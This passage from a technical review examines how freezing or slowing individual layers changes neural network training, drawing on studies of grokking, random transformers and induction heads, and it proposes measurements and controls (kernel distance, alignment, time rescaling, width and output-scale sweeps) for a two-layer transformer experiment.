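| Embedding size | 128 | not reported |
| Hidden units | 512 | 256 |
| Optimiser | Adam | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Weight decay | 0.001 | 1 |
| Effect of freezing the embedding | slow convergence | grokking suppressed |

Two of the differences should have the opposite effect. Salah and Yevick trained on a larger share of the pairs, which should make generalisation easier. They also used much stronger weight decay, which shortened the delay before grokking in their experiments.

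Their lower learning rate is a better candidate explanation. They don't say how long they trained the frozen network, and if it needed many times longer than the control run, they may have stopped it too early. The two reports may not conflict. AlquBoj and colleagues don't specify whether training or validation accuracy converged slowly, so a network that fitted its training data slowly and never generalised would match both descriptions.

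The embedding size determines whether freezing the embedding reduces the network's capacity. AlquBoj and colleagues use 99 tokens and 128 embedding dimensions. Random embeddings of that size are linearly independent, so the first layer can map each token to any set of hidden values, whether or not the embedding is trained. Their frozen network can therefore compute everything it could with a trained embedding. The same holds for Salah and Yevick's network if the embedding has at least 53 dimensions, but a smaller frozen embedding would limit what the first layer can do.

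A network can learn slowly without losing capacity, and uneven learning speeds seem to explain the slow convergence better than limited flexibility does. The forward factor of the first layer's kernel term depends on how similar the frozen embeddings are to one another. For 97 random vectors in 128 dimensions, its largest eigenvalue is roughly 200 times its smallest, so plain gradient descent would learn some distinctions between tokens about 200 times more slowly than others. Adam changes these relative speeds, but training the embeddings can even them out under either optimiser.

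Salah and Yevick also observed that the frozen embedding had none of the structure of trained ones, where the values form two peaks near ±0.4 and the similarities between numbers form diagonal bands. Frozen weights can't develop structure, so any structure would have to appear in the first layer's response to each token, which is where an experimenter should look for it. As in Kalra and Barkeshli's language models, the harm from freezing may depend on how fast the embedding was learning in the control run.

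### Training only the embedding and readout

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze everything except the embedding and readout. They trained two-layer transformers on four tasks: addition modulo 199, retrieval of the value paired with a given marker, addition of ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. They used AdamW with a learning rate and weight decay of 0.001. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random seeds.

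| Task | Embedding and readout only, width 1,024 | Embedding and readout only, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

In the retrieval task, only about 2.4% of the wide network's weights were trainable, but it still formed an attention pattern like that of an induction head. One head in the first layer linked each value to its marker, and one in the second layer found the value for the queried marker. In modular addition, the embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks.

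These results are evidence against the worry that freezing most of a network makes it lazy and prevents circuits from forming. Zhong and Andreas measured how much of the variation in the embeddings lay in the ten directions that varied most, though they didn't measure the tangent kernel. For modular addition, the share was 73% in the partly frozen network and 42% in the fully trained one. It would be about 10% in random embeddings of this size. The embeddings therefore changed greatly during training, and so did the input to every frozen layer.

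Zhong and Andreas conclude that random transformers already contain some algorithmic abilities, which training can reach by finding a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs. They leave open whether fully trained networks form their circuits the same way. Their experiment shows that these circuits don't require trained attention weights, but it doesn't show what the attention weights do when they are trained too.

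The parametrisation makes the comparison between widths harder to interpret. Zhong and Andreas followed GPT-2 and drew most initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 at every width. In SP, the standard deviation would be 0.031 at width 1,024 and 0.25 at width 16, so the narrow network's frozen attention weights are about 12 times smaller than in SP.

Training can correct this, but not in a frozen layer, and layer normalisation prevents the embedding from compensating with larger inputs. With these initial weights, attention scores in the width-16 network stay between about −0.4 and 0.4, whatever the embedding learns. One token can then receive at most about 2.3 times as much attention as another, or about 4% of the total if there are 60 others. At width 1,024, the score limit is above 50, which is more than enough for attention to focus sharply on one token.

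The frozen fully connected layers have a similar problem. At width 16, the inputs to their activation function stay below about 0.2 in size, where the function is nearly linear. The narrow network may therefore fail partly because its frozen weights are too small. Repeating the experiment with initial weights on the SP scale would test this. Width also matters in its own right, since even the fully trained network of width 16 scored only 12% on retrieval, while picking one of the values in the sequence at random would score about 13%. Zhong and Andreas warn that their trends may change with details of the parametrisation.

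They also froze more of the wide network:

| Task | Readout only | Embedding only | Both, except position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training data | 47.9% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Modular addition, new data | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 17.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

The kernel lower bound for modular addition already suggests that the readout-only network will generalise poorly. The network also fitted less than half of its training data, evidently because 1,024 fixed features were too few to classify about 37,600 pairs. It was both lazy and short of capacity, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

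The network that trained only its embedding has a kernel that can change, and it solved the other three tasks perfectly, but it did little better than chance on new modular sums. Freezing either the embedding or the readout therefore makes the network fail at modular addition, although a network that trains both can learn the task with everything else left random. An experimenter who froze one part at a time would have found that the embedding and readout were both necessary, and could easily have assumed that the attention layers between them were at least as important.

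Freezing part of a network clearly reduces its capacity on tasks that require storing a lot of information. Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer networks of width 128 to memorise random answers to 262,144 questions. The fully trained network got 81% right, and the partly frozen one got 4.5%. The partly frozen network had 40% as many trainable weights but stored only 6% as much information, so counting trainable weights understates the loss. On simple children's stories, a partly frozen network of width 512 did about as well as a fully trained network of width 32, even though the partly frozen one had about 14 times as many trainable weights.

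Adding frozen layers didn't help with the stories, where four-layer networks did worse than two-layer ones. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) later offered an explanation. In deep random transformers with standard initial weights, the representations of different tokens become more alike with each layer. They connect this collapse to the finding that partly frozen networks use only a few directions, and show that rescaling the random attention can prevent the collapse. The harm from freezing therefore depends on the initial scaling as well as the number of frozen weights.

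### Freezing parts of an induction head for 300 steps

The experiments so far froze parts for the whole of training, but Bietti and colleagues used a temporary freeze to find the order in which the parts of an induction head develop. Their training sequences imitate the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare's plays, except that a few trigger characters are each followed by the same character throughout a sequence. They choose these successors anew for each sequence, so the network has to learn from the first occurrence of a trigger what follows it later.

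The transformer has two attention layers with one head each and a width of 128. For this experiment, Bietti and colleagues trained only three matrices:

- the first head's key matrix, which makes each position attend to the one before it
- the second head's key matrix, which finds the character that followed the trigger earlier
- the second head's output matrix, which turns that character into a prediction

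The experiment trained only three attention matrices. The embedding, readout and other attention matrices stayed frozen for the whole run, and the fully connected layers were removed. Training used SGD with a momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.2, and some of the three matrices stayed frozen until step 300. A probe measured what share of the required associations each matrix had stored.

The output matrix learned the right associations even with both key matrices frozen at random values, although the network's predictions were still poor. The key matrices learned nothing unless the output matrix had learned first. The second key matrix learned more easily with the first frozen than the first did with the second frozen, but training both together worked better still. Bietti and colleagues conclude that the circuit forms from the top down, beginning with the output matrix and ending with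 the first key matrix.

The usual objections are weaker here than in the other experiments. The three trainable matrices are enough to solve the task, so freezing the others doesn't remove necessary capacity. Weight decay would have shrunk even an unfrozen matrix's initial weights by at most about 6% in 300 steps. The embeddings have a length of about 1 at any width, so a step at a fixed learning rate changes a matrix's output by the same proportion at any width. Bietti and colleagues compare these updates to those of hidden layers in μP, so a 300-step freeze should have much the same effect in a wider network.

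The gradients also support the order. The second key matrix can improve only if attending to the right character makes the right prediction more likely. With a random output matrix, attending to that character raises and lowers predictions at random, so the gradient has no useful direction. The output matrix can learn while attention is still uniform, because the right character contributes a little to the average and, over many sequences, is present more reliably than any other.

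In the two-weight network with equal starting weights, freezing either weight had the same effect, so freezing couldn't show which one learns first. Bietti and colleagues' network resembles a version in which the attention weight a starts at a small positive value and the output weight w starts at zero. The gradient of a is then zero until w has grown, while w can learn immediately. Freezing w therefore stops all learning, while freezing a only slows it.

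This asymmetry comes from the starting values, so the order isn't a fixed property of induction heads. If the output matrix already stored the right associations at the start, the key matrices could learn immediately. Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps can build the circuit in a simplified model, but their proof updates the matrices one at a time in the top-down order, so it shows that this order works without ruling out others.

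Better support comes from a run in which Bietti and colleagues trained all the matrices of the simplified model together, along with a linear feed-forward layer. The output matrix again improved quickly at first, and the full circuit took longer to form. The timing of the later stages is less certain, because they suggest that the two key matrices help each other learn, and freezing one interrupts this feedback. A matrix released after its partner has already learned may therefore take a different amount of time to learn than it does in the control run.

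### Random keys or random attention

Dong and colleagues completely froze the key and query matrices, which Bietti and colleagues suspected of delaying the circuit, and induction heads still formed. They compared four versions of a Llama-style transformer, a common design for language models:

- a standard version in which everything learns
- a version with the query and key matrices frozen at random values
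- a version with the fully connected layers frozen
- a version called MixiT, in which the attention scores themselves are random and fixed

How much one position attends to another depends on the text in the first three versions, but only on the positions in MixiT. Dong and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters for each task by grid search. The table shows accuracy on two tasks that require induction heads, and loss on two collections of text. The first task is retrieval with up to 30 pairs, and the second is to follow a chain of such look-ups.

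| | Standard | Fully connected layers frozen | Queries and keys frozen | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Chained retrieval | 99.99% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Loss on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on educational web text | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Freezing the queries and keys lowered scores by about three percentage points on both tasks. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token was about 10% lower than in the standard version on educational text, and about 25% lower on Wikipedia text. Dong and colleagues also found attention patterns typical of induction heads in the frozen version, and concluded that transformers have a built-in tendency to form such circuits.

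This result is the strongest evidence against the worry about lazy training. The attention scores depend on the frozen matrices and on the activations that enter them. Training the embedding, value matrices and fully connected layers changed those activations enough to turn random heads into induction heads. Such a substantial change in the heads' inputs rules out lazy training for that part of the network.

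MixiT's failure on retrieval isn't evidence of laziness either. It reflects lost capacity, because a head whose attention ignores the text can't search for a matching marker, however long the network trains and however much its features change. MixiT scored 11%, close to the 13% expected from guessing randomly among the values in the sequence. It matched or slightly beat the standard version on modular addition, ten-digit addition, parentheses and classifying restaurant and business reviews, none of which requires this kind of search.

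In a separate test of memory, freezing had a cost even when the network could still choose where to attend. The version with frozen queries and keys kept 92% of the trainable weights but memorised only 69% of the random answers, compared with 100% for the standard version. If stored information were simply proportional to the number of trainable weights, it should have memorised about 92%. With the fully connected layers frozen, the network kept half its trainable weights and memorised 19%. (The text of the paper swaps the storage figures for these two versions, but the parameter counts in its table show which is which.)

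Tuning the learning rate separately for each version makes it less likely that a frozen network did badly because its learning rate suited only the standard version. But if the best learning rates differ, the times at which induction heads form in different versions aren't directly comparable. The accuracies and losses show that the heads can form when the queries and keys are frozen, but not whether freezing delayed them.

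The results of Bietti and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues are compatible because different parts of their networks were free to learn. Bietti and colleagues froze the embedding and the matrices that carry information from the first head to the second, so the network could focus its attention only by changing the key matrices. Dong and colleagues left those frozen parts trainable, and their network learned through them when the queries and keys were frozen. In Zhong and Andreas's network, training the embedding and readout was enough.

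A slow key matrix can therefore be the bottleneck in Bietti and colleagues' simplified model without being one in a fully trainable transformer. Testing this would require slowing the key matrices while leaving the embedding and value matrices trainable, and recording which of these change more than in the control run. If the embedding partly compensates for the slowed key matrices, a short delay in learning would show how well the network can compensate, but would be little evidence of how much the key matrices contribute when nothing is slowed.

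## Measurements and controls that tell slower learning from a change of regime

If the steps are small, cutting every layer's learning rate tenfold leaves the weights on the same path and makes training take ten times as long. Cutting only one layer's rate changes the direction of each step, and so the path, unless either that layer or all the others are barely moving. "Only slower" therefore has to mean that the network's predictions, features and circuits develop in the same way but later, not that the weights go through the same values later. In a change of regime, the kernel and features have changed by a clearly different amount than in the run with the original learning rates, when the two are compared at an equally good fit to the data.

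At equal times, the slowed run may look lazy only because it has barely started learning. The experimenter should therefore compare the two runs at equal loss, for example when each has reached 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of its initial loss. The experimenter also needs several control runs from different random weights to measure how large a difference chance alone produces. Geiger and colleagues trained 10 to 20 networks per setting for this reason.

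### How much the kernel has changed

To measure kernel distance, the experimenter picks a few hundred test examples and one output, and calculates the output's gradient for each example. The dot products of these gradients form a matrix K. Kernel distance compares its initial value K₀ with its current value Kₜ:

kernel distance = 1 − (K₀ · Kₜ) / (‖K₀‖ ‖Kₜ‖)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the slowed run and the control have the same kernel distance at equal loss, the result is consistent with slower learning. If their distances differ by much more than those of control runs differ from each other, the regime has changed.

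Because kernel distance ignores growth, it is always zero in the network with two weights and one input. Geiger and colleagues use a measure that includes growth:

relative change = ‖Kₜ − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖

For the two-weight network, the ratio is 0.01 from the large start and 100 from the small one. In their experiments, the boundary between lazy and rich training was at a ratio of about 1.

The two measures also have different scales. For a small change in the kernel's shape alone, kernel distance is about half the square of the relative change, so a relative change of 10% gives a distance of about 0.005.

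Both measures miss an intervention that reweights layers without changing any layer's term, such as slowing the second layer in the two-pattern, two-layer example. Comparing the two runs' initial kernels with the learning-rate factors included does detect it, giving a distance of 0.17. The experimenter should therefore calculate the kernel with the factors, to see what the intervention did at the start, and without them, to see how the features changed later.

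### Change of any kind, or change towards the task

Bordelon and colleagues count any change in the tangent kernel as feature learning. A narrower definition requires the kernel to change towards the task. Lou and colleagues measure this with centred kernel alignment, although they note that researchers haven't agreed on the best measure of feature learning. For a task with a single output, let y be the list of correct answers with its average subtracted, and K_c the kernel matrix after subtracting row and column averages. Then

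alignment = (y · K_c y) / (‖K_c‖ ‖y‖²)

The value lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 if the kernel groups examples exactly as the answers do. The numerator alone is proportional to how far one gradient step from an uninformed guess moves the outputs towards the answers. It is also a sum over layers, so the experimenter can calculate the slowed layer's share of this movement.

Four examples show how the two definitions can disagree. Suppose the first two have the answer +1 and the others −1, and that the initial kernel treats all four as unrelated. Training could then strengthen either the grouping that matches the answers or an irrelevant one that pairs the first example with the third:

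| Kernel after training | Kernel distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0 | 0.58 |
| relevant grouping strengthened | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| irrelevant grouping strengthened | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The first definition counts both changes as feature learning, while the second counts only the relevant one. If training has only been slowed, the slowed run and the control should have the same alignment at equal loss. If alignment stays near its initial value in the slowed run but rises in the control, the slowed run has probably become lazier.

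Comparing alignment at equal loss can mislead when the loss is on a plateau. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, found that in very rich training the last layer's features align with the task while the loss is still almost flat. Two runs on the same plateau can therefore have equal loss but very different alignment, so the experimenter should compare them after the loss has dropped.

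Meeting either definition does not show that a particular circuit formed. In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, training only reweights features present at the start. The kernel changes, and on hard tasks the loss falls faster than in lazy training, but no new computation appears. Alignment also depends on how the experimenter codes the answers. If it is based on the next token, it shows only whether two texts end with the same token, not whether the model can find where the answer is in the text, as an induction head must.

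The circuit needs its own measure. Singh and colleagues gave their transformer two labelled images and a third to classify, and scored each head by its attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one. Removing any one second-layer head hardly affected accuracy, because the others compensated. Keeping only the strongest head in that layer still gave 98% accuracy. An experimenter who removes one head at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the circuit is missing.

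### How much each layer's activations have changed

For every layer, the experimenter can record the activations h on the same test examples and calculate

‖hₜ − h₀‖ / ‖h₀‖

In a transformer, h should be what the layer adds to the residual stream, because the stream also contains everything earlier layers added. If every layer's ratio matches between runs at equal loss, training has probably only slowed down. A much smaller ratio in one layer shows that its features have become lazier, even if the network as a whole has not.

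The ratio includes changes passed on from earlier layers, which Haas and colleagues' split separates from the layer's own contribution. A small ratio at a single width doesn't prove that training is lazy. In lazy training the ratio should shrink as 1/√n, where n is the width, so confirming laziness requires measuring at a second width. Geiger and colleagues made a quick check of this kind by taking one gradient step at several widths and measuring how fast each layer's units began to change.

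### Training with a fixed kernel

Geiger and colleagues also tested whether a network's kernel accounts for how well it generalises. They replaced the network with a linear model whose features are the gradients at a chosen set of weights w₁:

f̃(w, x) = ∇f(w₁, x) · w

Only w is trained, so the kernel stays fixed. One such model used the gradients from the start of normal training and another used those from the end, and their test errors were compared with the network's. For a network that sorts small colour photographs into two groups, the model with the final kernel did essentially as well as the network.

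To apply the test to a slowed layer, the experimenter runs it for both the control and the slowed network, keeping the learning-rate factors in the linear models. The useful comparison is between each network and its initial kernel:

- If the initial kernel does as well as the slowed network but clearly worse than the control, the slowed network has probably become lazy.
- If the gap is the same for both networks, the result is consistent with slower learning.
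- If there is no gap for either, the test can't tell the regimes apart on this task.

The third outcome is common, and the gap can have either sign. In most of Geiger and colleagues' tests with 10,000 training images, fully connected networks generalised better when trained lazily. A convolutional network did better with feature learning on colour photographs, and neither regime was clearly better on pictures of clothes. A slowed network with a lower test error may therefore be lazier, and one with an unchanged test error may have changed regime. The final kernel's success is weak evidence about circuits, because the network learned that kernel from the training labels.

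A test that needs less compute is to compare the networks' predictions directly. Atanasov and colleagues trained convolutional networks at different richness settings and correlated their outputs for the correct class of each test image. The correlation was 0.99 between two lazy networks, 0.96 between two rich ones and 0.71 between a lazy and a rich one. If a slowed network's predictions agree with the control's as well as two control runs agree with each other, it has probably learned the same function, though it may compute it with a different circuit.

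### Where the controls come from

The measurements above compare finished runs. Controls are additional runs, or changes in how the experimenter sets up and compares runs, that rule out other explanations. Some have been tested only on questions other than the effect of slowing a single layer, and others follow from the theory but have no published test.

| Control | Origin |
|---|---|
| Rescaling time | published for changes of output scale by Geiger and colleagues and Atanasov and colleagues; its use for one slowed layer is a derivation |
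| Several widths in μP | published as a check of the parametrisation; its use for one slowed layer is a derivation |
| Matched-update baseline | derivation |
| Learning rate × weight decay held fixed | used across widths by Kalra and Barkeshli; its use for one slowed layer is a derivation |
| Varying the output scale | published by Atanasov and colleagues for equal rates; at unequal rates, a derivation |
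| Slowing a different layer | derivation |
| Clamping activations | published by Singh and colleagues |

### Rescaling time

If a slowed run is only slower, stretching the control's time axis by one factor should make the two learning curves coincide. Geiger and colleagues compared networks that differed in output multiplier α and width n. In lazy training the loss curves coincided without stretching, and in rich training they coincided when time was divided by α√n.

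The experimenter can test for this by dividing the time the slowed run takes to reach several milestones by the time the control takes. The two-weight network shows what to expect:

| Share of the target reached | Start at 10, a slowed tenfold | Start at 0.1, a slowed tenfold | Start at 0.1, a frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 30 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.0 | 68 |

In the first two columns, a single stretch factor nearly fits the whole curve, so training is only slower. In the third column, no single factor fits because freezing changed the regime.

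The middle column also matters for claims about bottlenecks. While both weights are small, they grow together at a rate of √(η_a η_w), where η_a and η_w are their learning rates. Cutting either learning rate tenfold divides the growth rate by √10, so growth takes about 3.2 times as long. The imaginary experiment at the start had the same threefold delay, which on its own doesn't show that attention was the bottleneck. To support that claim, the experimenter would have to cut another layer's learning rate by the same factor and find a clearly smaller delay.

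Loss curves can also look alike when the regime has changed, as in Kunin and colleagues' one-neuron model with a slowed readout. The experimenter should therefore stretch the circuit-measure and kernel-distance curves by the same factor as the loss curve, and check whether each curve matches its counterpart from the other run.

### Repeating at several widths

In μP, multiplying a layer's learning rate by 0.1 should have nearly the same effect at every width once the network is wide enough. To test this, the experimenter first checks that the control's learning curves stop changing noticeably as width grows. In Atanasov and colleagues' fully connected networks, with widths from 32 to 512, the curves settled at smaller widths for rich networks than for lazy ones. The run with the reduced rate must then show the same delay relative to the control at each width.

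If the delay keeps changing with width, the networks differ in something besides the factor. Some layer may be scaled incorrectly, or the network may still be too narrow for the theory to apply. A delay that is stable across widths rules out width as an explanation, but it doesn't show that training is only slower. If the factor makes training lazier in μP, it will do so to the same degree at every width.

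### A matched baseline and fixed decay

Published learning-rate factors are relative to the experimenter's own control run, which may already contain a nearly frozen layer. They would be easier to compare if they were relative to a baseline in which the layers' updates are matched. To find this baseline, the experimenter trains the control for about 100 steps and measures how much each layer's own weight changes have altered its output, relative to the output's initial size. The experimenter then adjusts the layers' learning rates until these ratios agree.

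Suppose the changes are 1% for the embedding, 2% for the first attention layer, 4% for the second and 8% for the readout. With Adam, the change is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so multiplying the learning rates by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively brings all the changes to about 2%. If the first attention layer's learning rate is then multiplied by 0.1, that layer changes 10 times more slowly than the second in the matched baseline, compared with 20 times in the original control.

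Matched updates give a clear reference point, but they don't necessarily produce a good network. Everett and colleagues found that the best learning rates for different layers can differ widely. Layers matched after 100 steps may also no longer match later in training. The method fails for a layer whose output starts at zero, because there is no initial size to compare with.

If training uses weight decay, the experimenter needs a second slowed run with ten times the decay strength in that layer, to keep the product of learning rate and decay strength unchanged. If both slowed runs show the same delay, slower decay of the initial weights isn't the cause. If only one run shows a delay, the result is ambiguous, because the weights also settle at different sizes in the two runs. Training without weight decay avoids the problem if the network can learn the task that way.

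### Varying the output scale

Atanasov and colleagues subtract the network's initial output and then, like Tong and Pehlevan, divide by γ. A small γ makes training lazy, and a large γ makes it very rich. (Bordelon and colleagues use the same letter for the relative learning rate of the hidden weights.) The best learning rate depends on γ, so changing only γ also makes training unstable or needlessly slow.

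A model with one repeated weight shows why. With L layers that share the weight w, and w starting at 1, the output is

f = (w^L − 1)/γ

For a target of 1, w has to reach (1 + γ)^(1/L). At that point the second derivative of the squared loss is

L² · w^(2L − 2) / γ²

Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. If γ is small, w ends close to 1 and the learning-rate limit is proportional to γ². If γ is large, w ends near γ^(1/L) and the limit is proportional to γ^(2/L). Atanasov and colleagues found the same powers of γ in fully connected and convolutional networks trained with SGD.

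For L = 3, reducing γ from 1 to 0.01 calls for a learning rate 10,000 times lower, while raising γ to 100 allows a rate about 22 times higher. In very rich training, the early plateau lasts for a number of steps proportional to γ divided by the learning rate. At γ = 100 it would last 100 times as long if the learning rate were unchanged, but only about five times as long at the best rate. An experimenter who forgot to retune could easily mistake the longer plateau for an effect of the slowed layer.

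With Adam, the size of the gradient doesn't matter, so the learning rate only has to match how far the weights must move. Atanasov and colleagues therefore get a learning rate proportional to γ for lazy training and to γ^(1/L) for very rich training. In networks that add each block's output to a running sum, as transformers do, the power of γ for very rich training with SGD depended on depth and on how the blocks were scaled. These powers are therefore only a starting point for tuning a transformer.

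To check for a change of regime using γ, the experimenter trains the control and the slowed network at several values of γ, tuning the learning rate for each value and always keeping the slowed layer at a tenth of the others' rate. If the two networks have similar kernel distances at every γ, the tenfold slowdown hasn't changed the regime. If the slowed network instead resembles a control with a smaller γ, both in kernel distance and in the shape of its learning curve, the slowdown has acted like a reduction in γ. A stronger test is to raise γ for the slowed network until its kernel distance matches the original control's. If a missing circuit then forms, its absence was probably due to laziness.

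The sweep has practical limits:

- At γ = 0.001, weight changes can be close to the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit numbers, and Atanasov and colleagues needed double precision below that. A γ between 0.001 and 0.01 was lazy enough for nearly all their tasks.
- With cross-entropy, learning rates well above γ² can make the loss shoot up and then settle in a flatter region. Such a run isn't a valid lazy reference, even though γ is small and the network ends up trained.
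- Setting the readout to zero is not a substitute for subtracting the initial output. With a zero readout no gradient reaches the earlier layers, so in lazy training only the readout learns.

### Clamping activations instead

Singh and colleagues fixed chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training, without changing the learning rates. In one experiment, they made one first-layer head attend fully to the previous token from the start. The loss still had a plateau followed by a sudden drop, so a missing previous-token pattern was not the only cause of the plateau. When they supplied the entire matching operation, so the model only had to learn copying, the loss fell smoothly from the first step.

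Clamping answers a different question from slowing. It shows how the rest of the network learns when one part is already finished, and it avoids disputes about parametrisation and the relative speed of layers. But it has confounds of its own:

- It can make the task easier. To clamp the whole first layer, Singh and colleagues fed its ideal output to the second layer separately from the original input, whereas an ordinary network has to disentangle the two.
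- It can disable something useful. When they forced all the first layer's heads to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.
- Clamping by fixing weights depends on where the weights came from. The second layer learned much faster when the fixed first layer came from a network with the same random start than when it came from a different one. Singh and colleagues therefore clamped activations instead.

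Clamping can also change the regime. In the earlier three-weight network f = abc, clamping c at its final value of 1 raises the initial kernel from 0.0003 to 0.02, and the output reaches one half after 2.3 time units instead of 9.1. Clamping b at 1 as well makes the kernel constant and training lazy. The loss then falls smoothly, as it did when only copying remained. Singh and colleagues take a smooth fall as a sign that no interacting parts remain, which fits this model. But we can't tell from the curve how quickly the last part would learn in the full network, where its gradient is much smaller at first.

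### A complete design for a two-layer transformer

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an induction head forms late because the first attention layer learns slowly. A convenient base is Singh and colleagues' model, which has two attention layers with eight heads each, a width of 64 and no fully connected layers. They trained it with Adam at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The experimenter converts it to μP, trains without weight decay and matches the layers' updates. The factors below are relative to that baseline.

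| Run | First attention layer | Second attention layer | Embedding and readout | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | 1 | 1 | reference |
| Slowed | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | the intervention |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | an example of training that is only slower |
| Swapped | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | tests whether the first layer is special |

For each of ten random seeds, all four runs start from the same weights and use the training data in the same order. The uniform run should reproduce the control's curves, stretched tenfold in time. If it doesn't, the step size or Adam's settings are affecting the result, and the experimenter has to fix that before interpreting the slowed run.

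Singh and colleagues' ordinary runs took about seven minutes for a million sequences on a 2018 laptop. If the three slower runs take up to ten times as long, all forty would take about a day and a half, not counting the measurements.

At each loss checkpoint, the experimenter records the attention difference between the right and wrong labels, the change in each layer's activations, and the kernel on 256 test sequences. The kernel can be computed for the score of the first label in the sequence minus the score of the second. The correct answer is then +1 if the third image matches the first and −1 if it matches the second. The kernel's alignment with these answers reflects the search for the matching image, regardless of its label.

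The experimenter then repeats the control and slowed runs at widths 128, 256 and 512, and at γ = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They increase the width by adding heads of the same size, and tune the learning rate on the control for each setting. At γ = 0.01, Adam's rule gives steps of about 10⁻⁷, so these runs need double precision. A slowed layer can make training unstable at the control's learning rate, so one further pair of runs should use a third of that rate.

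If the induction head takes three times as many steps to form in the slowed run, the other results determine what that means:

| Other results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All curves fit one stretch factor, kernel distances match at equal loss, and the swapped run has a much smaller delay | slower learning, with the first attention layer setting the pace |
| The same, but the swapped run has an equal delay | slower learning, with no single bottleneck |
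| Kernel distance is much lower in the slowed run, and raising γ restores both the distance and the shape of the control's curves | a lazier regime |
| Kernel distances match, but the loss and the attention difference need different stretch factors | a change in the order of learning |
| The delay is the same with a factor of 0.1 at γ = 1 but changes steadily with width | a scaling error or a network that is too narrow |

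If the first explanation fits, the experimenter still doesn't know which part of the layer limits the speed of learning. Singh and colleagues found that the first layer both affects where the second layer attends and helps supply what it copies, so slowing the whole layer slows both functions. When they removed the five first-layer heads that don't attend to the previous token, but kept the second layer's attention patterns, accuracy fell to 34% because those heads help supply what the second layer copies.

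Two more runs can show whether the delay comes from slower learning of where the heads attend or of what they pass on. One slows only the query and key matrices, which determine the attention pattern, and the other slows only the value and output matrices, which determine what the heads pass on. Repeating the control and slowed runs with one head's attention fixed on the previous token gives an independent check. If the delay disappears, it probably came from learning to attend to the previous token. If it remains, it probably came from learning what to pass on to the second layer.
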